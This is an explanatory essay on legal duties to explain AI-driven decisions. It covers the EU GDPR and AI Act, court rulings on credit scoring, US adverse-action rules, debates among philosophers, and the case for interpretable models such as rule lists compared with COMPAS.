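# Should law require explainability or interpretability of advanced AI systems?

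## Europe's dispute over a right to explanation and how the courts resolved it

A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer identified in court only as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment the operator had relied on. Her complaint eventually led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

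Her case is part of a wider debate over whether the law should make organisations explain what their AI systems do. Banks, employers and public authorities use such systems to score and sort people. Many are statistical models fitted to data, with no written rules to read. Some laws already require an explanation, but people disagree over whether they should, what an explanation must contain, and whether anyone can explain a large neural network, the technology behind today's leading AI.

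People often use the same name for three different legal duties. A law may require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects, which is what CK wanted. It may allow only models whose workings a person can follow. Or it may require a developer to explain to a regulator what happens inside the model. A legislature can impose any one of these duties without the others, and arguments for one often give little support to another.

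Explainability is whether someone can give understandable reasons for a system's output, by any method. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the model's actual workings. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or, as was largely the case for CK, because its owner keeps it secret. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to trace how it reaches each output. For black boxes, engineers usually resort to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output and is not merely plausible. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as a higher income or one fewer missed payment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability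 try to identify the internal components and computations behind a neural network's behaviour.

Standards bodies define explainability and interpretability differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 risk management framework, ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability to what its output means in context, nearly the reverse of the usage above. The international bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A 2021 transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE bases explainability on how readily a non-expert can understand the information. If a legislature uses either word in a statute without defining it, the courts will have to settle much of its meaning.

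### The disputed text

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if an organisation makes it without meaningful human involvement. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

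Articles 13 to 15 each entitle a person subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information unprompted, and Article 15 lets the person request it.

Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret the regulation's articles but are not legally binding.

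### Three readings from Oxford and New York

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation, under which users could ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. At a minimum, they wrote, an explanation should show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that a reader could tell which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. They were not sure this was possible for every model, and asked what hope there was of explaining the weights in a multilayer neural network. Their brief legal argument rested at first on recital 71 and, in a later version, on Articles 13 and 14.

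Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished two things a person might want explained. The first is system functionality, which for a credit-scoring system includes its general logic, the types of data it considers and the purpose of the score. The second is a specific decision, including which data the system considered in one applicant's case, how much weight it gave them and how they led to her score. An organisation can explain only system functionality before a decision is made, but it can explain both afterwards.

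Wachter and colleagues went through the possible legal sources. Recital 71 refers to an explanation of a specific decision, but it is not binding, and Article 22, which is, lacks those words. An earlier draft had contained a right to explanation, and the legislators appeared to have dropped it on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 impose duties of notification. Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 in light of how courts and national laws had treated its predecessor in a 1995 directive, and concluded that it gave access only to information about how a system functions. In their view, this left people with a limited "right to be informed". They added that even a full right to explanation would cover few cases, because it would apply only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They were not opposed to explanation, and proposed legislative steps to strengthen the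 GDPR because they feared it would prove too weak.

Later the same year, Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected to both papers. They argued that Goodman and Flaxman had asserted a right without working it out. In their view, Wachter and colleagues had narrowed "right to explanation" to one kind of explanation, argued against that, and then used "right to be informed" for what was itself a right to an explanation of the system. Selbst and Powles also worried about the practical effect of the Wachter paper's title, which they expected the first defendant in court to cite.

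They started from Articles 13 to 15, which they read as requiring that information about the logic involved be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training. Under the functional test they proposed, the information must at least enable her to exercise her rights, for instance to contest the decision under Article 22, or to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Beyond that minimum, they wanted flexibility about method, so that a fixed formula for explanations would not rule out useful neural networks that could be explained in another way. They also argued that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, organisations cannot lawfully use the technology for that purpose.

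Selbst and Powles also objected on technical grounds to the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally returns the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the system, combined with a person's data, is enough to determine its decision about her. This is true of an ordinary credit score but less true of language models, which usually generate text partly at random, a possibility Selbst and Powles allowed for in a footnote. The argument is also limited because neither side thought the GDPR required a complete explanation, and a partial one can leave a person with no idea why she was refused. Their simpler argument, about the word "meaningful", was better. A list of a model's features would allow some error checking but little else unless it included enough about their weight to make sense of an individual result.

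### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice first addressed the question indirectly, in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, the main German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the lender would have had to provide an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how the score was calculated, while the agency, which did know, would have had no duty to explain. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Wachter and colleagues had pointed out that the text could equally mean only a right to object.

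CK's case had been on hold pending that ruling. Austria's data protection authority had earlier ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information to her. The company sued, citing trade secrecy, and lost in a federal court in 2019. It then supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had done enough. CK sued, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data as processed, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also hand over scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna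 court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it reached (paragraph 57). The court based this on the right to contest a decision under Article 22, which a person cannot exercise effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form (paragraph 58).

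The judges then set out what counts as an adequate explanation. Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The organisation should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, and need not disclose the full algorithm (60). It must let the person understand which of her data it used, however complex the operations were (61). For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (62). The judges presented this kind of counterfactual explanation as one option and left the choice to the national court. Whether such explanations are reliable is a separate and difficult technical question.

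Paragraph 61 of the judgment mentions only which data the organisation used. The press release for the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Press releases are not binding, but the longer wording fits better with the phrase "actually applied" in paragraph 58 and with the judgment's order that the company explain any difference between the real profile and what it had told CK.

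The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring a faithful explanation, but the Court of Justice gave CK limited means of checking that she had received one. The Vienna court had warned that a company could supply false information, and had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision rested on what she was told. The Court of Justice replied that she could check the accuracy of her own data under another part of Article 15, and it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

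The judgment sets a procedure for handling trade secrets, which in criminal trials can keep a defendant from examining the software used against him. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 and 76). Officials will therefore sometimes see more than the affected person does. Because the balancing has to happen case by case, Austria's law, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, was incompatible with the GDPR (75).

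Of the 2017 positions, Selbst and Powles's was closest to the Court's ruling. The Court located the right in Article 15, derived its content from what a person needs to contest a decision and, as they had, compared how different language versions render "meaningful". Goodman and Flaxman correctly argued that a right existed, though it is narrower than their abstract suggested. The minimum explanation they proposed, an account of how inputs relate to outputs, is fairly close to what the judges would accept.

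The Court's ruling contradicts the central claim of Wachter and colleagues, because the right to an explanation covers the result in a particular case. The Court did not rely on the drafting history they had cited. Several of their other points stand, however. The Court used Recital 71 to help interpret Article 15, not as a source of rights. People are not automatically entitled to the whole algorithm, and trade secrets must still be considered. The right still applies only to solely automated decisions with serious effects, so an organisation that gives a human reviewer real authority over the decision may fall outside it.

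### The fine on Uber

The value of that human reviewer became clear in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) ranks it as the second-largest GDPR penalty, after Meta's 1.2 billion euro fine. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights association. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

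Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The effect was significant because a driver without an account earns nothing through Uber. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the Dutch authority's finding to the complete absence of human intervention. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

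Uber disputes some of the facts. It says it never automated a permanent deactivation. The Next Web reports that Uber puts the number of drivers across Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 at 126. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. Even if the fine stands, it is better evidence of the penalty for removing humans from a decision than of the quality of explanation the law requires, because Uber was fined mainly for letting software decide alone.

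### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring. Three of its provisions concern explanation, each for a different recipient.

| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Date for stand-alone systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider must design the system so that the deployer, the organisation using it, can interpret its output, and must supply instructions for doing so | 2 December 2027 |
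| Article 86 | The deployer must explain to an affected person the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |
| Annex IV | The provider must keep documentation for authorities on the system's general logic, main design choices and the relevance of its parameters | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 fills part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, notes that the article covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a human takes the final step. It excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. None of the three provisions requires inherently interpretable models. A provider can sell a black box if the deployer can use its output sensibly, and the "general logic"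 in Annex IV is far less detailed than an account of a neural network's internal computations.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act did not include the right in Article 86. The Commission drafted the Act as product-safety law, with duties on those who make and use the systems, and left individual rights to the GDPR. More than a hundred civil-society organisations objected that year and asked for a right to an intelligible explanation. The member states left it out of their joint position in 2022, but the European Parliament included it in 2023, and it remained after the final negotiations. Resistance to the idea predated the Act. As early as January 2017, Nick Wallace of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, called the supposed right in the GDPR a harmful restriction on artificial intelligence.

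The European Union has now postponed most of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* defers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the deferred part includes Article 6, the rule for classifying a system as high-risk. A deployer can therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. An applicant can answer that the legislators chose what to postpone and left this right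 alone. The text supports both readings. On the applicant's reading, a bank already owes its customer an explanation, but the supplier of its scoring system has more than a year before it must provide the information the bank needs to write one.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. They must document the architecture, the training process and the main design choices, and developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. No article requires developers to make a model interpretable or to explain its internal workings. The closest provision is in the 2026 amendment, which lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order "access to, and explanations relating to," the AI systems it supervises. These include systems that a developer builds on its own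 general-purpose model. The European Union did not define what such an explanation must contain, so a meeting with engineers could be enough, or the office could require much more.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, adds a rule for lenders. If a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated means, the consumer is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks involved.

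In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. The proposal is in a bill on data law, separate from the July 2026 amendment, which did not change the GDPR. The proposal would keep the right to contest such decisions, on which the Court based the right to an explanation. If it passes, companies will be able to make more decisions by software alone and will probably owe more people an explanation.

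## The case for a duty to explain decisions, and laws that impose one

The Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation because she could not contest her credit rating without one. Supporters of a duty to explain argue more broadly that someone who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot spot a mistake in it, challenge it as unfair, or work out what to do differently next time. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a blog post, illustrates this with university admissions. A rejected applicant who knows the criteria can see whether her gender counted against her, and a future applicant who knows that maths grades and community service count can start preparing. The post concludes that nobody should use an AI system for decisions this important if the system is impossible to explain.

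### Vredenburgh's argument for a moral right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh developed this reasoning into a full argument for a moral right in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

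Vredenburgh identifies an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. A punishment, for example, is legitimate only if the person had a chance to avoid it by following the rule. The interest matters most in institutions people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders, where officials have power over them and know things they do not. Secret or very complex algorithms threaten this interest, though she thinks an impenetrable bureaucracy does so in much the same way.

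Vredenburgh then asks whether evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. She replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what a red score meant or whether it was a fair basis for rejecting them. She argues that they need to know why the employer considers the test relevant.

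She wants institutions to state their rules and the reasons for them, and to tell people what generally produces the result the rules reward, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. This differs from the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice was willing to accept. A borrower who acts on that advice improves her finances rather than just learning how to get a better result from the model.

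Cost is the hardest part of the argument. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, while one tailored to each person may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh settles for a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it, as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. She points to an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year, which overstated what seasonal workers earned in lean periods. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge false debts without an explanation of their individual cases.

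Some systems may be too complex to describe accurately at a high level. If such a system imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid it wherever people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. For benefits such as jobs, she would accept a vaguer explanation. She expects few systems to be forbidden, because engineers can build a simpler model that imitates a complex one, and she regards explanations based on these models as possible and cheap. If the simpler models turn out to be inaccurate, her argument will rule out many more systems than she expected.

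### Philosophers who reject a general right

Elanor Taylor doubts that anyone can supply the explanations that the moral case calls for. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), she imagines a bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Knowing that this factor made a difference does not tell the applicant whether the decision was fair. The bank might care about loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it goes along with being rich. To judge, the applicant needs the reason the factor counted, and Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask software for reasons. She also objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced.

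Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works inside. She admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy, which is a serious gap. Statistics may show that a lender refuses too many women, but a woman it refused could not learn from them that the lender has her salary wrong. A law can also require a bank to state its reasons for choosing its model and criteria, even if the model itself has no reasons.

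Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to get, or not the best way to give people what they want from it. They accept that it is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. In credit, at least, errors are not that rare. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about 5 per cent of consumers had mistakes in a credit report serious enough to get them worse terms. Consumers could find many of these mistakes by reading the report, without any explanation of the score, but someone who does not know that the report caused her refusal has little reason to check it.

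A 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* by Cordasco and Véliz challenges Vredenburgh's argument. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers, human or AI, have to discover the right criteria as they go, and that a general duty to give full explanations would therefore make decisions worse. They still think people are sometimes owed such explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection depends on how much accuracy a lender or employer would lose, which varies by use.

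*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends requiring explainability in a way that does not depend on understanding an AI system's inner workings. It argues that institutions should avoid AI that largely takes over a decision and leaves people to check its outputs. It would allow them to use an opaque system in a supporting role, even for high-risk decisions, if they can still explain the decision itself.

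Łukasz Górski, a Polish researcher who builds explanation tools, also argues that the duty should be to explain the decision rather than the model. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), he argues that rejected credit applicants need a justification, which a technical explanation does not supply. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired, and they would not accept "the expert said so". Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. Post-hoc methods, which assign weights to inputs or highlight passages of text, mainly serve developers. When he and a colleague showed lawyers the output of these methods, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it.

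He is right that a list of weights does little to help an applicant, and the Court of Justice made a similar point when it ruled that a complex formula was not an adequate explanation. But a bank can justify refusing a loan with persuasive reasons that have nothing to do with why its model gave a low score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules and the output of explanation tools, but warns that these models can state falsehoods as fact. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what the bank's model actually relied on, which a well-written justification could conceal.

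### Specific reasons under US credit law

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to state specific reasons whenever they take "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a limit. The lender must either send the customer the statement of reasons or explain how to get it. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and under its official commentary they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so Taylor's worry about holding software to a higher standard than bank managers does not apply here.

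The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model. Lenders may try post-hoc explanations, but these only approximate the model, and lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. The bureau warned that this may be impossible for some models.

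The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the bureau's own sample forms, which list common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if it is not the real one. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) quotes the bureau's example of an applicant refused because of their profession. Venable (2023) quotes another, of a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped.

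| Actual reason | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| A low score caused by the age of the applicant's car | "You did not achieve a qualifying score" | "Age of automobile" |
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | One that names the profession |
| The kind of shop where the customer used her card | "Purchasing history" | One that gives details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods |

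The first row also shows how little the law demands. The lender must disclose that the car's age counted against the applicant, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Under the commentary, the lender need not describe how or why it counted. That is less than the Court of Justice promised CK and much less than Vredenburgh or Górski would want. The American rule is stricter about accuracy, however, because the lender must disclose the factors it actually used.

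Industry lawyers objected to the second circular. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) contends that the bureau was demanding more detail than Regulation B does, and notes that one authority the bureau cited was a 2008 complaint, which is an allegation and not a ruling. The objection has some force for the shopping example but much less for the applicant refused over her profession, since a notice about her income would give the wrong reason.

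On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 one (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The bureau did not dispute their content or conclusions, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation* by NCLC, a consumer law organisation. Its stated policy was to avoid issuing guidance at all. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

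Withdrawing the advice did not change the Act. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, and applicants can sue lenders that give none. But the bureau no longer officially states that this duty rules out models lenders cannot explain. The argument for that conclusion is still strong, because neither the Act nor the passages of Regulation B that the bureau quoted make an exception for complicated technology. A duty to explain individual decisions can therefore rule out some black-box models even if the law does not mention interpretability.

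### France and other duties on government

France imposes a more detailed duty, but only on public bodies. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 entitles a person to an explanation of an administrative decision based on an algorithm. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, list what a 2017 decree requires officials to provide on request:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
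- the data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

Unlike the GDPR, the French rules also cover algorithms that only assist an official. They do not apply in some areas, such as national security.

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a law that let the administration make more decisions by algorithm alone. Officials must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without officials' control and validation, or if officials cannot disclose its operating principles because they are secret.

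This bars some models, but the phrase about self-revising algorithms does not exclude most neural networks, because they stop learning before deployment. A system that keeps learning can also satisfy that condition if officials check and approve each update. The requirement of a detailed, intelligible explanation is the bigger obstacle, because it rules out any network that officials cannot explain, even one that never changes. An agency can still use such a network to advise an official who makes the decision, but it must then give the person affected the four items in the decree.

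In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud. The court found that the system was too opaque for anyone to verify and that it violated the right to private life. Canada's directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made, and it sets stricter duties for decisions with greater impact.

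### New rules in California and Colorado

Two American states will extend such duties well beyond credit on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Both states' rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. In California, people will be able to ask how a system processed their information, including its parameters and output, and how the business used the result. These rules apply only if the decision is not reviewed by a human with the knowledge and authority to change it, so a business can avoid them by adding such a reviewer.

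Colorado's law, which replaced a broader act that never took effect, also covers systems that only assist a decision, if they materially influence it. After an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person affected may correct factual errors in their data, but not scores or predictions.

The best-known federal proposal is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the impact of their systems. It failed in three successive Congresses before its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Attempts to override state AI laws have received more news coverage. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing those laws, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and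 on 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still described both sets of rules as taking effect on 1 January.

### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Unexplained scores have the most serious consequences in criminal justice, where developers have often kept their software secret. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk of reoffending. *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, an article in the student magazine Stanford Rewired, attributes the length of the sentence largely to that rating. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence, and that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if the score is not decisive and they receive a written warning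 that the developer does not disclose how the program weighs the factors.

Checking the inputs is not always enough. In a case described by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his assessment, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the weights were secret. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not let developers withhold evidence from criminal defendants as a trade secret. A judge can instead order the defence to keep the material confidential.

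Developers reply that competitors could copy code that took years to write, and that outsiders can test whether a program works without reading it. In 2015 a California appeals court accepted a trade-secret claim for TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court required the same developer to let a defendant's experts examine the code under a confidentiality order. This approach protects the business while allowing its claims to be checked, as does the EU procedure of showing the secret to a court or regulator first. Tests of average accuracy are valuable, but Rodríguez could not have learned from them how one wrong answer affected his score. Secrecy may also be unnecessary if, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin maintains, a simple public model can predict reoffending as well as COMPAS.

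### Who uses the right, and what they receive

Edwards and Veale support explanation rights but warn against relying on them. They say that even requesting one's own data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively. Someone who obtains an explanation may find nothing wrong with it, because discrimination often becomes visible only when researchers compare many people's results. The explanation may also come too late to help. Edwards and Veale compare the right to online privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads but which let companies claim consent. A right that is hard to use can create an "illusion of remedy", because the legislature appears to have solved the problem.

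The available evidence gives them some support. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues had customers ask 26 insurers in five European countries how they set premiums, and found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. The sample is small and covers only one industry. CK fared worse, since she had to fight for more than five years. Górski cites research showing that banks use their ability to interpret models mainly for internal development, not to inform customers.

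These problems are a reason to design the duty differently, and existing laws offer some ways to do so. In the United States, the lender must send its reasons or tell the customer how to get them without being asked, so she does not need to suspect anything. Vredenburgh's free experts would help people who cannot interpret what they receive, and could notice patterns across many cases that no single applicant would see. A notice may also help even if nobody reads it. US courts have reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. That is plausible, but the CFPB's circular supports it with court opinions and a Senate report, not with measurements of lenders' behavior.

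## The case for requiring something else: interpretable models, testing or review

Experiments have repeatedly shown that post-hoc methods can give unfaithful explanations of black-box models. In response, some critics would keep black boxes out of serious decisions and use interpretable models instead, while others would allow black boxes and judge them by their results.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

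Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, the best-known advocate of interpretable models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely right. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, while one that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the rest, and a borrower cannot tell whether hers is one of them. This goes a little too far, because "the age of your car counted against you" can be true without reproducing a whole credit model. But someone still has to check that it is true, which is hard with a black box.

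Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score the judge consulted in *State v. Loomis*. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a project Rudin worked on, tested whether a short list of rules could do as well. Their algorithm produced this one, which predicts whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years:

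- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest total, which is the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. In the accuracy test the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the cases to be included. The algorithm also proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total.

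The team used 6,907 records from Broward County, Florida. They fitted ten lists, nearly identical to the one above, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a gap much smaller than the variation between tests. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, so neither method is a good guide to what one person will do. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers, and Rudin points out that if staff get one in a hundred wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

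The short list has faults too, but anyone can see them. It treats young men more harshly than young women, which a court might not allow, and a version that ignored sex was about as accurate. Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues could identify a likely reason. The lists rely on age and prior offences, and the Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and have longer criminal histories.

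COMPAS is an odd example of a black box, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore mainly weakens the case for secrecy. In the same experiment, random forests and other hard-to-follow methods did no better than the short lists, which is more relevant to complex models.

### Why a simple model may be as accurate

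Rudin explains such ties by the Rashomon effect, the tendency of many different models to fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the best available model has error L, the Rashomon set contains every model with error at most L + ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that no database records, so one of two people with identical files may reoffend while the other does not. No model can predict that part, and training a complicated one to do so only fits it to accidents in the training data. Many models therefore end up with about the same accuracy. If simple functions can closely approximate complex ones, a large Rashomon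 set will probably contain a simple model. This is not guaranteed for any particular dataset, so someone has to look for one.

The evidence is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults just as well, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. She gained more from showing engineers a model they could read, because their comments helped her correct the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match a boosted model, which combines many trees.

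Newer results are less one-sided. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a developer's report on a large neural network for tables, shows it beating all its rivals on a benchmark of 51 datasets. But the benchmark's rating depends on how often a model wins, so it does not show how much accuracy a bank would gain by switching to the network.

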